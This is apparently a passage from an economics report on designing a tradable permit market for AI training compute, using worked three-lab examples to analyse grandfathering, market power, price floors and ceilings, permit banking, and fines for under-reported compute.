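Grandfathering can increase the use of compute before the market even opens. If labs expect the regulator to reward past use, an extra unit of training today brings free permits later. Neuhoff and colleagues work out an example for carbon in 2004, the year before the European market began. Suppose a company thinks there is a 50% chance that each tonne it emits will earn 0.7 of a free permit in 2008, when permits will cost €20, and discounts this by a factor of 0.9 a year for five years. The expected gain is

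0.5 × 0.7 × 0.9⁵ × €20 ≈ €4.1 per tonne

Emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide in 2004 therefore had a cost of *minus* €4.1.

The three labs would behave in much the same way. Assume that one year's use determines how the regulator divides all 150 permits in the next year, when each will be worth $30 million, or $27 million today. Each lab takes its rivals' use as given and trains until the loss on another unit equals the value of the extra permits that unit earns. Labs A, B and C then use about 109, 90 and 71 units in the baseline year, a total of 270 instead of 240. The extra training barely changes the division of permits. A gets 60.5 instead of 62.5, B still gets 50, and C gets 39.5 instead of 37.5. If the baseline determines allocations for three years, total use in the baseline year rises to about 311 units.

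The race can also loosen the cap. Bornstein and Bedi model grandfathering as giving each company permits for a fixed fraction of its past use, with no fixed total. If the regulator promises 0.625 permits per unit of baseline use, expecting to issue 150, the labs raise their baseline use to about 277 units and the regulator has to issue 173 permits. The permit price drops to about $22 million.

A lab could report extra training without doing it. Labs gain from over-reporting training in the baseline year and from under-reporting it in every later year, so a regulator that audits a lab only when measured compute exceeds reported compute will miss the baseline lies. For example, Lab A could log three units of serving users as training, then log training as serving once the market opens. The regulator therefore needs to audit labs whose baseline-year reports look too high. A year of reports before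 the market opens can help set the cap, but basing free permits on those reports is risky.

#### Choosing a baseline that labs can't change

The standard remedy is to base permits on a period that has already ended. Costello and Grainger doubt that this still works. Permit markets are now so common that companies may have expected one well before the government announced it, and for many resources nobody measured each company's past use. They add that policymakers often ignore the advice. The EU announced its carbon market in 2001 and based permits on emissions from 2001 to 2004, which gave companies time to emit more.

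For compute, the first objection is probably still weak, because few labs can have planned their training around a permit market that exists only in proposals. It will get stronger if a government takes up one of these proposals. The measurement problem is serious, but cloud bills and electricity records go back some years, and nobody created them with permits in mind.

Costello and Grainger propose "Reverse-Grandfathering", in which existing companies still receive free permits, but those that use more before the market starts receive fewer. They simulate a hypothetical market in fishing rights on the high seas, using satellite tracking data on 4,898 fishing firms. In the simulation, when firms expected ordinary grandfathering, fish stocks and economic welfare fell well below their levels with no regulation. Under the reverse rule, overfished stocks began to recover before the market opened.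 Because the market is hypothetical, these results test the rule's logic but not how real firms behave.

For compute, the reverse rule has an extra advantage. Under it, labs have reason to under-report their use both in the baseline year and later, so the same audits would work throughout. But the largest labs would dislike the rule, and winning their consent was the main reason to give permits away.

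### Why updating raises the price but not the gain from cheating

Updating turns the one-time race into a permanent incentive. Neuhoff and colleagues write the real cost of emitting one unit as

c_t = p_t − u × β × p_(t+1)

where p_t is this year's permit price, p_(t+1) is next year's and β is what a dollar next year is worth today. The company gives up a permit now but earns a fraction u of a permit for next year.

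Suppose each reported unit of compute in the three-lab market earns half a permit next year, and β is 0.9. All the labs comply, and the market is the same every year, so the permit price is constant. The net cost of a unit of compute is then 1 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55 of the permit price.

1. Each lab uses compute until another unit is worth 0.55 × p. Together they use 240 − 3 × 0.55 × p.
2. The cap is still 150, so 0.55 × p has to equal 30.
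3. The price is therefore 30 / 0.55, or about 54.5.

The labs still use 70, 50 and 30 units. The cap forces the real cost of a unit to be 30, and the price has to rise until it is. (The labs earn 75 free permits a year this way, and the regulator auctions the other 75.)

Hiding a unit saves a lab $54.5 million because it needs one permit fewer. But a unit it doesn't report earns nothing, so the lab also gives up half a permit next year, worth about $24.5 million today. The net gain from hiding the unit is $30 million, exactly as it was without updating. The condition for full honesty becomes

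F′(0) ≥ (p_t − u × β × p_(t+1)) / d

At a detection probability of 0.1, the fine on the first hidden unit still has to be $300 million. A regulator who used only the permit price would set it at $545 million, which is higher than necessary but errs on the safe side. This assumes that a lab earns no free permits for hidden compute that an audit later proves.

Updating also saves the labs less money than a fixed baseline does. If the regulator auctioned every permit, the labs would pay $4.5 billion a year. If it gave half the permits away using a fixed baseline, they would pay $2.25 billion for the rest. With updating, they would pay 75 × 54.5, or about $4.1 billion, because the permit price is higher. Updating might therefore do little to win the labs' support.

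The permit price becomes very high as the free share grows. *Incentives and prices in an emissions trading scheme with updating* (Rosendahl, 2008) finds that the permit price always exceeds the cost of cutting emissions, and most likely by several times unless the regulator auctions a significant share. If every reported unit earned a full permit in the three-lab market, the price would be $300 million. That price would also be fragile, because it would depend almost entirely on next year's free permits. If labs thought they had only a 90% chance of receiving them, the price would drop to about $158 million, even though no lab's need for compute had changed.

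#### When the result fails

Lange and Böhringer (2003), in *On the Design of Optimal Grandfathering Schemes for Emission Allowances*, confirm that permits proportional to past emissions can be efficient in a closed market. This depends on every firm facing the same rule. If only A earns half a permit per unit, the permit price is $35.3 million. A's real cost per unit is $19.4 million, so it uses about 81 units while B and C cut back to 45 and 25. The total value of the compute falls by about $84 million. B and C now gain $35.3 million from each unit they hide, so a first-unit fine of $300 million no longer deters them from hiding units.

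A lab that expects to leave the market, whether through bankruptcy, a sale to a rival or a move abroad, has no use for next year's permits. At a permit price of $54.5 million, it gains the full price from each hidden unit, and the fine has to be $545 million to deter it. A failing lab is also the least able to pay such a fine.

The result can also fail when firms can buy permits from outside the market. The same paper finds that in a small market that takes its price from a larger one, free permits should not depend on firms' past actions. If the three labs can buy unlimited foreign permits at $30 million each, the price can't rise to offset updating. A unit then effectively costs only $16.5 million, and the labs use 190.5 units instead of 150. Neuhoff and colleagues expected something similar in Europe, where companies could bring in permits from projects abroad and high prices might also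 weaken governments' resolve.

### Free permits for a dominant lab

When A has to buy all its permits, it asks for fewer than it wants in order to keep the price down. If it had free permits to sell, it would want the price high. *Market Power and Transferable Property Rights* (Hahn, 1984) models a market in which one firm can move the price and all the others take it as given. In this model, the total cost of meeting the cap is lowest only when the dominant firm's free permits exactly equal the number it chooses to use, because it then has nothing to buy or sell and gains nothing by moving the price.

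Suppose A receives e free permits and everyone complies. As in the auction, the price is (q − 10)/2 when A uses q units, but A now pays only for q − e permits. Its profit is

100q − q²/2 − (q − e) × (q − 10)/2

This is highest when

q = 52.5 + e/4

Every four free permits therefore lead A to use one more unit. The table assumes that B and C bid truthfully and that all permits trade at a single price. It also assumes that the regulator divides free permits in proportion to baselines of 100, 80 and 60 units, except in the last row, where A gets all of them. Dollar amounts are in millions.

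| Allocation | A's free permits | A uses | Permit price | Loss in total value | Auction revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All auctioned | 0 | 52.5 | 21.25 | 230 | 3,188 |
| Half free, half auctioned | 31.25 | 60.3 | 25.2 | 70 | 1,887 |
| All free, by past use | 62.5 | 68.1 | 29.1 | 3 | 0 |
| All free, to A | 150 | 90 | 40 | 300 | 0 |

Grandfathering looks best here only because A's share by past use happens to be close to the 70 units it would use in a competitive market. The loss grows with the square of the distance from 70, so giving A 140 permits is as bad as giving it none, and giving it all 150 is worse. If the baseline dates from a time when A was much smaller or larger, grandfathering could easily do worse than a half-and-half mix.

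Hahn draws two practical lessons in his thesis, which contains an earlier version of the model. A large polluter doesn't necessarily have market power, and when it does, its effect on the price depends on how many permits it buys or sells, not on how many it uses. A regulator who knew every firm's demand could choose the dominant firm's free permits so that it had no reason to trade. In practice the regulator would have to ask the dominant firm how many permits it needs, and the firm would exaggerate the number.

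The efficiency losses are also small next to the auction revenue. By Cramton and Kerr's rule of thumb, a dollar of ordinary tax costs society $1.30. If the government uses the revenue to cut taxes, auctioning half the permits avoids about $566 million in tax damage, against an efficiency loss of $70 million. Auctioning all of them avoids about $956 million, against a loss of $230 million. On these numbers, the full auction is better even though A underbids. If the government doesn't use the revenue to cut taxes, Hahn's result is a reasonable argument for giving A some free permits.

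Real traders may exploit their market power less than the model predicts. Cason (2003) ran laboratory permit markets with either one seller or two. Prices and profits were on average somewhat higher with one seller, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and results were usually much closer to the competitive outcome than to the monopoly one. However, a company with economists on staff may be more skilled at using a monopoly than students who held one only briefly in an experiment.

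#### Who cheats

With weak enforcement, A's free permits also affect which labs hide compute. Van Egteren and Weber (1996) conclude in *Marketable Permits, Market Power, and Cheating* that a dominant firm cheats less as its share of a fixed number of permits grows, while the other firms cheat more. Total cheating could therefore rise or fall.

In the three-lab market with a detection probability of 0.1, A still ends up holding 52.5 + e/4 permits. If A gets 62.5 free permits, it hides 11 units and B and C hide about 9.5 each. If A has to buy all its permits, it hides almost 19 units. If A gets all 150 permits free, it hides nothing and B and C hide 15 units each. The hidden total is again 30 units in every case, which is peculiar to this example.

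In the last case, A gains nothing by hiding a unit and selling the permit it saves, even though the price is $25 million. Selling one more permit lowers the price of all 60 permits that A sells, so it adds only $10 million to A's revenue, which is no more than the expected fine on the first hidden unit. Malik proves that, in general, a dominant seller needs a smaller fine to stay honest than a firm that takes the price as given.

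Handing out permits on this basis would be a mistake. Malik found an error in van Egteren and Weber's analysis of a dominant seller that complies, and showed that there is no simple rule for whether giving such a firm more permits helps or harms society. The three-lab market suggests using the result more modestly, to decide which labs to monitor most closely. The regulator should focus on A if it auctions most permits, and shift attention toward B and C if it gives A a large surplus.

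A lab given a large surplus may also leave some permits unused, as Malik warned. In his model, a dominant firm holds permits back only if it received more than it could ever use. If the cap were 180 and A received all the permits, A would use 100 units, sell 70 permits at $35 million and keep 10 off the market to hold up the price.

### Labs that don't trade

Free permits reach the labs that value them most only if labs trade, and many companies in the EU carbon market trade little. Borri, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Inefficiencies of Carbon Trading Markets*, examined every recorded transaction in that market from 2005 to April 2020. About 40% of regulated companies made no trades in a given year, and in the first phase the share was close to 60%.

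Many companies didn't trade even though their free permits didn't match their needs. Of the companies that didn't trade, a quarter received less than 75% of the permits they had to surrender, and another quarter received more than 137%. Borri and colleagues see this as a serious failure of the market. That may be a little harsh, because a company can cover a shortage with permits saved from earlier years or keep a surplus for later. Still, the lack of trading suggests that many companies treat their free permits as an allowance to use up rather than as something with a price.

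Companies that did trade made most of their purchases in April, when permits were due and prices rose by more than 10% on average. Borri and colleagues estimate that buying late cost companies about €5 billion. Roughly one company in ten, however, traded more than four times the number of permits it surrendered, and they estimate that these companies made about €8 billion, apparently by using private information.

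AI labs have more money at stake than a typical paper mill, so they would presumably be more attentive. However, the buyer of a lab's permits is a direct rival, which gives the lab a reason not to sell that the mill doesn't have. Under full grandfathering, C has 37.5 permits and would do best to sell 7.5 of them at $30 million each. The compute it gives up is worth almost as much, so the sale leaves it only $28 million better off. If C expects to lose more than that from customers switching to A's next model, it will keep the permits.

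If nobody trades, the total loss is about $56 million a year, because grandfathering happened to put the permits close to where they are worth most. This match would not last. If A and C changed places a few years later, so that C had the most valuable uses for compute and A the least, the yearly loss with the old free permits and no trading would be more than $1 billion. An auction avoids this problem because the labs don't have to sell to one another.

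### Mixing free permits with an auction

In a hybrid, the regulator gives the labs some of the permits to win their consent and sells the rest. The size of the auctioned share affects more than revenue. Neuhoff and colleagues report that governments could auction at most 5% of their permits in Europe's first phase and at most 10% in the second. If the regulator auctioned 5% of the permits in the three-lab market, only 7.5 would be on sale. Lab A would have about 59 free permits and want 11 more, so it could buy all 7.5. The price would then be a poor guide to what permits are worth to anyone else, and a newcomer would have to buy from its rivals.

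The auctioned share can rise over time, perhaps starting at half and going up by ten percentage points a year to reach 100% after five years. Labs then get the most help while they are adjusting, and the public gets the revenue later. A's underbidding becomes more costly as its free permits run out, but by then other bidders and traders may have joined the market. A fixed baseline is better for the free part, because it keeps labs from competing for permits that are about to disappear. The schedule should be in the law from the start, because labs will lobby to stop the share from rising. The share could also differ between companies. Since 2013, most European power generators have had to buy all their carbon permits, while factories that compete with foreign rivals still get many free. A similar rule for AI would require evidence about which labs could really move abroad.

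#### A reserve for newcomers

Most European governments reserved some free permits for new entrants. Neuhoff and colleagues warn that this lowers the cost of entry and distorts investment, to a degree that depends on how the regulator hands out the reserved permits.

If a fourth lab, D, enters the market and values compute exactly as C does, the price rises to $37.5 million, given a cap of 150 and price-taking labs. C and D then use 22.5 units each. If the regulator gives D a fixed gift of 15 permits, D is $562.5 million richer but still uses 22.5 units. If the regulator instead gives D half a permit for every unit it uses, D expands to 38.6 units and C shrinks to 17.1. The two labs are otherwise identical, so D is larger only because its permits are cheaper.

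A fixed gift is therefore better, and it can help a newcomer that is short of cash. But Lab A could set up a subsidiary and call it an entrant, or a start-up could collect the permits and sell them without training anything. To prevent such abuse, the regulator could require entrants to be independent of existing labs and to return any permits they don't use. It can auction whatever remains in the reserve at the end of the year.

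#### Consignment auctions

In a consignment auction, the regulator gives a lab free permits but makes the lab offer them in the public auction. The lab receives the money from their sale and bids for as many permits as it needs. California requires its large private electricity companies to offer their free permits this way and to use the money to benefit their customers.

The American sulphur dioxide programme gave away almost all its permits, but the government held back about 2.8% each year, auctioned them and returned the money to the power plants that would otherwise have received them. The auction gave companies a public price while there was still little private trading, and it guaranteed that newcomers could buy some permits. The same share of 150 permits would be about four, too few for an AI lab to enter the market.

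If the regulator makes labs consign all their free permits, all 150 go through the auction. C no longer has to decide whether to sell to A, because the auction sells C's permits to whoever bids most. A newcomer can bid for any of the 150. The labs keep the value of their free permits, so their political support should continue.

Consignment doesn't reduce A's market power. If A consigns e permits and buys back q at price p, it pays p × q and receives p × e. Its net payment is p × (q − e), the same as if it had kept its free permits and bought only the rest, so A still aims for 52.5 + e/4 units. Consignment requires less cash than a normal auction only if the regulator settles both sides of the account at once. Otherwise C would have to find $900 million for its 30 permits before receiving the $1,125 million from the 37.5 it consigned.

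## Price floors, price ceilings and saving permits for later

A regulator can choose how many permits to issue and who gets them, but it can badly misjudge their price. Suppose a new kind of product makes every unit of compute worth $10 million more to each lab than the regulator expected. If all three labs comply, the permit price rises from $30 million to $40 million. If each unit is instead worth $10 million less than expected, the price falls to $20 million.

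A price collar limits these swings. The floor is usually a reserve price, so the regulator won't sell permits at auction for less and keeps any that go unsold. At the ceiling, the regulator sells extra permits at a set price to any lab that wants them. With a floor of 25 and a ceiling of 35, the labs want only 135 permits at the floor price in the bad year, so the regulator keeps 15. In the good year they want 165 at the ceiling price, so it sells 15 more than the cap.

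Roberts and Spence showed in 1976 that a permit market with a price floor and ceiling usually serves society better than a plain permit market or a plain tax (recounted in Stranlund 2011, *The Economics of Enforcing Market-Based Pollution Control*). The ceiling loosens the cap when cutting back turns out to be expensive, and the floor tightens it when cutting back is cheap. Their result is for pollution, and a ceiling on the price of compute permits is harder to justify if the regulator chose 150 permits because it expects serious danger above that level.

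Price floors and ceilings also restrain a dominant lab. In the single-price auction with honest labs, lab A bid for only 52.5 permits and pushed the price down to 21.25. With a reserve price of 28, its best bid is for 66 permits, and the loss in total value falls from about 230 to 12. A ceiling of 40 would stop lab A from shutting out lab C, because C could always buy the 20 permits it wants at that price from the regulator.

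A reserve price works only on permits that the regulator plans to auction. If the regulator gave away 95% of the permits, it would have 7.5 left to withhold, half of what it would have to withhold to maintain the floor in the bad year. It could instead maintain the floor by buying permits back, but then a lab could hide some of its compute and sell the regulator the permits that would have covered it.

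### Floors and ceilings when labs cheat

When enforcement is weak (a detection probability of 0.1 and a fine that starts at $100 million), the permit price in the three-lab market settles at 20 and the labs hide 30 units of compute. Each lab hides compute until the expected fine on one more unit equals the permit price, so a price floor or ceiling that changes the permit price also changes how much compute the labs hide.

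| Permit price ($m) | What the regulator does | Permits the labs hold | Total use | Hidden compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Sells 60 extra at a ceiling | 210 | 210 | 0 |
| 15 | Sells 30 extra at a ceiling | 180 | 195 | 15 |
| 20 | Nothing | 150 | 180 | 30 |
| 25 | Withholds 30 at a floor | 120 | 165 | 45 |

A ceiling therefore encourages honest reporting by loosening the cap, while a floor cuts total compute use but increases cheating. For every two permits the regulator withholds, total use falls by only one unit, because the labs hide one more unit of use. To bring total use down to 150 with a floor alone, the regulator would have to set the floor at 30. The labs would then hold 90 permits and hide 60 units, or 40% of the compute they use.

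*Enforcement and price controls in emissions trading* (Stranlund and Moffitt, 2014) shows that uncertainty about firms' costs can pass through the permit price into the cost of enforcement. The best policy then has higher expected emissions and a lower expected price than it otherwise would. In the three-lab market, with a first-unit fine of $100 million, full honesty requires a detection probability of 0.3 in a normal year, 0.4 in the good year and 0.2 in the bad one. A price collar from $25 million to $35 million narrows that range to 0.25–0.35, which makes audits easier to plan.

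A regulator would prefer a ceiling if it can't improve detection soon and most needs to know how much compute the labs really use. At a price of 10, it knows that they use 210 units, and it can reduce that total later as its audits improve. It would prefer a floor if extra compute is itself the danger and it can tolerate less reliable reports for a while. Once enforcement improves enough to raise the detection probability to 0.3, the price rises to 30 on its own and a floor of 25 has no effect.

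#### Weak enforcement as a hidden ceiling

Some economists have suggested that imperfect enforcement can limit the price as a ceiling does. In the earlier example, the flat fine of $100 million kept the price at 10 and total use at 210 units, the same result as an official ceiling of 10.

The public's expected income is also the same under both ceilings. Under the official ceiling it sells 210 permits for $2,100 million. Under the hidden one it sells 150 for $1,500 million and collects an average of $600 million in fines on 60 hidden units. Stranlund gives as one reason to prefer an official ceiling that collecting fines takes investigations and court cases. He adds that the public may come to see the companies as lawbreakers, that the regulator audits more than it needs to when prices are low, and that weak enforcement can't provide a price floor. For compute, another drawback is that the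 regulator wouldn't know about the 60 hidden units.

#### Fines that follow the price

Stranlund and Moffitt also favour tying the fine to the permit price, so that the regulator doesn't have to change its audits when demand changes. With a detection probability of 0.1, the fine must be ten times the permit price, but American lawmakers have considered much smaller multiples. According to Stranlund, a 2009 climate bill set the fine at twice the market value of a permit, and an earlier proposal set it at one to three times a recent auction price. Neither became law. A fine of twice the price would deter violations only if the regulator proved at least half of them.

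If the fine is tied to the permit price, labs could also try to lower the fine by lowering the price. In *Tying enforcement to prices in emissions markets*, Stranlund reports an experiment that compared three policies under changing costs. When the expected fine was fixed, cost changes led to many violations and large swings in emissions. Tying the audit rate to average permit prices almost ended cheating, but the number of audits then rose and fell with costs. Tying the fine to prices reduced cheating without ending it, and some participants sold permits cheaply, presumably to weaken enforcement.

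Three labs could do this more easily than the many firms in a large market could. The regulator can limit the damage by basing the fine on the auction price, which can't fall below the reserve price, rather than on the price of trades between labs. If the reserve price is $25 million per unit and the fine is ten times the auction price, the fine is at least $250 million per unit.

### Saving permits from one year to the next

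A price collar changes the number of permits when the price reaches the floor or ceiling. Banking also steadies the price, by letting labs save permits in years when the price is low and use them in years when it is high.

If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the strict path for the cap allows 150 permits in the first year and 50 in the second. Suppose the labs are honest and value each unit of physical compute the same in both years. If they can't save permits, the price is 30 in the first year and 65 in the second. Lab C values its first unit of compute at only 60, so it stops training in the second year.

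If they can save, and a dollar next year is worth 90 cents today, they do so until

p₁ = 0.9 × p₂

where p₁ and p₂ are the prices in the two years. Total use over both years also has to equal the 200 permits issued:

(240 − 3p₁) + (240 − 3p₂) = 200

The prices are then 44.2 and 49.1. The labs save about 43 permits, and C trains in both years. In a carbon market, this would be an improvement that did little environmental harm, because companies would emit the same total, with some of it later.

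For compute, the same saving defeats the purpose of the cap. The labs use about 93 units in the second year instead of 50. Since each operation now achieves three times as much, this is equivalent to 278 units of first-year compute, when the regulator wanted to hold the total at 150. At that rate, a permit saved for three years would support 27 times as much effective compute as when the regulator issued it. A lab could also save permits for several years and use them all on one very large training run, so allowing saving makes a separate limit on each model even more important.

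#### Expiry, limits and discounts

The regulator can make saved permits expire, limit how many a lab may hold, or count each saved permit for less. The table applies these rules to the same two years, with effective compute in first-year units.

| Rule | Permits saved | First-year price ($m) | Second-year price ($m) | Second-year use | Second-year effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permits expire at the end of the year | 0 | 30 | 65 | 50 | 150 |
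| Free saving | 43 | 44.2 | 49.1 | 93 | 278 |
| Labs may save 15 permits in total | 15 | 35 | 58.3 | 65 | 195 |
| A saved permit counts as one third | 0 | 30 | 65 | 50 | 150 |

The simplest rule is for permits to expire at the end of the year, but then a drop in demand in December can make the price collapse. Labs will sell spare permits for almost anything, or use them on training they barely value, because the permits are about to become worthless. A later expiry date, such as a year after issue, avoids this but lets a permit's effect triple before it expires.

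A holding limit is a compromise, and its size should depend on next year's cap rather than this year's, because 15 permits are a tenth of the first year's cap but almost a third of the second's.

Discounting saved permits deals with the problem directly. If a saved permit counts as one third of a permit the next year, it supports the same amount of effective compute whenever the lab uses it. In the example nobody saves, because saving would pay off only if the second-year price exceeded $100 million. Unlike expiry, though, discounting leaves a spare permit with some value. If labs expect next year's price to be $65 million, a saved permit is worth 0.9 × 65 / 3, or $19.5 million, today, so the first-year price shouldn't fall much below that.

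The discount has to match how fast efficiency improves, which is uncertain. If efficiency grew fivefold, a saved permit that counted for a third of its original compute would still support 1.7 times as much effective compute as before. The regulator could publish a cautious discount, perhaps counting saved permits at one fifth, and make them expire after one year. A programme to control ozone pollution in the eastern United States also discounted saved permits, but only when companies' total savings exceeded 10% of the year's allowed emissions. Companies then had to use two of the extra saved permits for each unit they emitted.

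A regulator that restricts saving can still steady prices with a price floor and ceiling. Stranlund cites a simulation of an American carbon market in which price limits provided most of the cost reduction that price limits and saving permits achieved together. A price ceiling also conflicts with saving if labs can save the permits they buy at the ceiling. A lab that expects a price of $65 million next year would buy as many permits as it could at any ceiling below $58.5 million and store them. Permits sold at the ceiling should therefore be valid only in the year of sale.

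#### Borrowing from future years

Some newer greenhouse gas schemes let companies borrow a limited number of permits from next year's allocation. With fast algorithmic progress, borrowing reduces total effective compute, because a lab that borrows one permit gives up three times as much effective compute next year as it gains now. But the lab gets its model earlier and keeps it even if it never returns the permit. A lab that owes many permits would also have a strong reason to lobby for a looser cap. Borrowing would suit small shortages late in the year, if the limit were low and labs had to return more than one permit for each one borrowed.

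### How saving rewards false reports

Suppose A holds 70 permits, uses 70 units and reports 60. It has enough permits for everything it used, but the regulator cancels only 60, so A keeps ten to use or sell next year. If the law penalised only labs with too few permits, A would have broken no rule.

Stranlund, Costello and Chavez (2005), in *Enforcing Emissions Trading when Emissions Permits are Bankable*, therefore propose a high penalty for false reports, tied to the permit price. In their model, a company that holds enough permits reports honestly if

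(1 − d) × β × p₂ < d × m

where d is the detection probability, β is today's value of a dollar next year and m is the fine on each unreported unit. The left side is the expected gain from keeping a permit that the company should have surrendered. The right side is the expected fine. With free saving in the example, p₂ is 49.1 and β is 0.9, so at a detection probability of 0.1 the fine has to exceed about $398 million per unit.

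The fine for openly reporting a shortage can be much lower. If the company also has to surrender the missing permits the next year, that fine only has to exceed

p₁ − β × p₂

When companies are saving permits, this difference is zero. A lab gains nothing by running short this year and surrendering a permit next year, because next year's permit costs just as much in today's money. In the final year of a scheme, a lab has no later permit to surrender, so the fine has to exceed the full permit price.

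A high fine for shortages can even make honest reporting harder to enforce. A lab that admits it is short of permits is certain to pay the fine, while one that lies pays only if the regulator catches it. If the shortage fine were $100 million per unit, the fine for a false report would have to rise from $398 million to about $1.3 billion to keep such a lab honest. Existing markets tend to set shortage fines well above the permit price, which is the opposite of what the theory recommends.

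A permit registry can show exactly how many permits each lab holds, so a compute regulator would do little good by spending money on policing permit shortages. It needs evidence of actual compute use. It also needs a fine for false reports that rises with permit prices as the cap tightens and pushes them up.

#### Two laboratory tests

*An experimental analysis of compliance in dynamic emissions markets* (Stranlund, Murphy and Spraggon, 2011) tested this theory on 72 students in Massachusetts. Groups of eight produced an imaginary good and traded permits over six periods. The supply of permits fell from 68 in each of the first three periods to 16 in each of the last three, which gave the students a strong reason to save permits.

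Under strong enforcement, each student faced a 70% chance of an audit. The fine for each unreported unit was 60 experimental dollars. The fine for each missing permit was 20 until the last period, when it rose to 100. Both early fines were below the expected permit price of about 79, but students still held enough permits 96% of the time and reported truthfully 92% of the time. When the researchers halved the chance of an audit, 27% of reports were false, but students were short of permits in only 8% of cases. Weak enforcement mainly led to false reports of use, as the theory predicts. Students still saved permits sensibly. They also lied less than they could have, although at a permit price of about 70 the expected gain from a false report was more than twice the expected fine.

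An earlier experiment gives more reason to worry about banking itself. *Emissions variability in tradable permit markets with imperfect enforcement and banking* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) reports on 16 sessions with a total of 128 students at Purdue University. Students could save permits in half of the sessions. Each group of eight received 32 permits a period. The students chose how much to cut their emissions, but chance then raised or lowered the result by up to two units. They could trade once more before reporting.

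The regulator used Harrington's two groups. Students in the good group faced a 30% chance of inspection and a fine of 60 per unit, while those in the bad group faced a 50% chance and a fine of 150.

Saving permits made prices much steadier. After independent random changes, the average price moved by 6 experimental dollars with saving and 18 without. After changes that tended to go the same way for everyone, as they might for labs that all benefit from the same discovery, it moved by 10.5 with saving and almost 28 without.

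But students were 11% less likely to comply when they could save permits. Average emissions exceeded the number of permits issued in all eight sessions with saving, but in only half of those without. Higher permit prices may partly explain this, since demand for savings raises the price and higher prices encourage cheating, but the difference remained after Cason and Gangadharan controlled for the price. They suggest that students saw more benefit in under-reporting when they could keep the permits. However, students without that option could have cheated just as profitably by selling their spare permits before reporting, and Stranlund calls the result a puzzle.

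The two experiments don't really contradict each other. In the earlier one, Purdue students paid the same fine per unit for both kinds of violation, and the researchers didn't analyze the two kinds separately. The later experiment set the fine for false reports according to the theory. It also had a high audit rate, and its audits always revealed the truth. Neither experiment included anything like algorithmic progress, which would make a saved permit more valuable and presumably increase the temptation to lie.

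### Price limits and saved permits in real markets

In the first phase of the EU carbon market, from 2005 to 2007, companies couldn't save permits for the second phase. When it became clear that governments had issued too many, the price fell almost to zero because the spare permits had no future use. Since 2008, companies have been able to carry permits from one phase to the next, but the price has still varied widely. *Cap and Trade with Imperfect Hedging* (Biais, Hombert and colleagues, 2026) reports a low of €3 a tonne in April 2013, after the financial and debt crises had reduced demand, and a peak of €100 in March 2023. The price stayed well above zero in 2013, probably because companies could still use spare permits later.

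It also left the market with a very large stock of unused permits. The EU responded with the Market Stability Reserve, which began operating in 2019. When companies together hold more than 833 million unused permits, the EU withholds some from upcoming auctions, and when they hold fewer than 400 million, it releases some. Unlike a collar, which responds to the permit price, the reserve responds to the number of unused permits.

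A similar reserve could easily work badly in a compute market. Labs may save permits because they expect a shortage, and withholding more permits would then make the shortage worse. False reports would also inflate the stock of saved permits. If labs hid 30 units of compute and saved the 30 permits this freed, the regulator would mistake the larger stock for weak demand and withhold permits. This would offset some of the hidden compute, but it would also raise the permit price, which would increase the reward for hiding more.

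Saving permits also favours companies with more money. Biais and colleagues find that companies in the EU market protect themselves against price changes by holding saved permits and futures that cover about two years of emissions on average. Companies with less capital save fewer permits, buy later in the year and rely more on futures, because a permit requires cash up front. An AI lab that saved 15 permits at $35 million each would tie up $525 million, which A could probably afford more easily than C. Biais and colleagues recommend that governments issue permits in the period when companies need them, rather than early. This suits compute particularly well, because a permit issued early becomes more powerful before it is used.

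The Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, a carbon market in the north-eastern United States, has a minimum auction price of about $2.70 a ton in 2026 and sells extra permits if the price reaches about $18. This is a soft ceiling, because the number of extra permits is limited and the price can keep rising once they are gone. In March 2014, the first auction to offer extra permits sold all 5 million available for the year. Limiting the extra permits keeps total use within a known maximum, which would matter more to a compute regulator than to a carbon regulator.

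California's carbon market has a price floor of about $28 a tonne in 2026 and a ceiling of a little over $100. If the state has to create extra permits at the ceiling, it must spend the money from selling them on equal emission cuts elsewhere. A compute regulator could copy this by taking the same number of permits out of later caps, but that would not undo the training the extra permits allowed.

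California's price floor also limited sales in May 2016, when buyers took only about a tenth of the current permits on offer. The state kept the rest to sell after prices recovered. With compute, holding unsold permits for later would have the same effect as letting labs save them. A permit sold next year instead of this year supports three times the effective compute, so the regulator should cancel unsold permits or reissue only a third of them.

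## Building the simulation and checking what it shows

The hand-solved examples change one thing at a time. In a real scheme, a lab deciding whether to save a permit would weigh next year's cap, the audit trigger and the fine, and its choice would change the price its rivals pay. To study these effects together, a designer needs a program that runs the market many times and records the results.

Nobody appears to have published such a simulation for compute permits. Christoph describes his audits and penalties only in words, and the closest work on AI does not include permits. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) compute how competing developers would split their spending between safety and performance. In their model, when the developers are alike, more expensive compute promotes safety exactly when extra resources raise performance faster than they raise safety. A permit makes compute more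 expensive, so a scheme could meet its cap and still lead labs to spend less on safety. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) studies how governments can get private regulators to deter reckless AI development, using a model in which successful strategies spread. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models how a single lab divides its compute under a regulator.

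Simulations of permit markets are more common, but they are about pollution and are useful here mainly for their methods.

### What to measure

The designer should choose the outcome measures before running the simulation, because afterward it is easy to pick one that makes the design look good. The table applies six measures to the weak-enforcement case and to the honest auction in which lab A underbids, both already solved by hand.

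| Measure | How to compute it | Weak enforcement | Lab A underbids |
|---|---|---|---|
| True compute over the cap | Total use minus the cap | 30 | 0 |
| Hidden share | Hidden compute divided by total use | 17% | 0% |
| Permit price ($m) | Clearing price | 20 | 21.25 |
| Value lost ($m) | Most value the same total could produce, minus actual value | 0 | 230 |
| Public revenue ($m) | Permit sales plus expected fines | 3,450 | 3,188 |
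| Concentration | Sum of the squares of the labs' shares of compute | 0.36 | 0.34 |

The two prices are almost equal, although the labs exceed the cap by a fifth in one case and not at all in the other. Concentration is slightly lower when A underbids, but only because A trains less than it would in a competitive auction. If the regulator worries about the most powerful model, the program should also record the largest amount of compute used by any one lab, which is 80 units for A in the first case and about 59 for B in the second.

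A seventh measure is the number of honest labs wrongly accused. The simulation should count audits of honest labs separately from fines on them, because an unnecessary audit takes some of a lab's time, while a mistaken fine could cost it billions.

A simulation from 2024 shows how much depends on the measure. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Carbon Market Simulation with Adaptive Mechanism Design*, built a market of five firms and a government, all of them programs that learn by trial and error. Over ten simulated years, the government hands out free carbon credits, while the firms produce goods, invest in cutting emissions and trade credits. The government learns to maximise

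production × equality × e^(−c × excess emissions)

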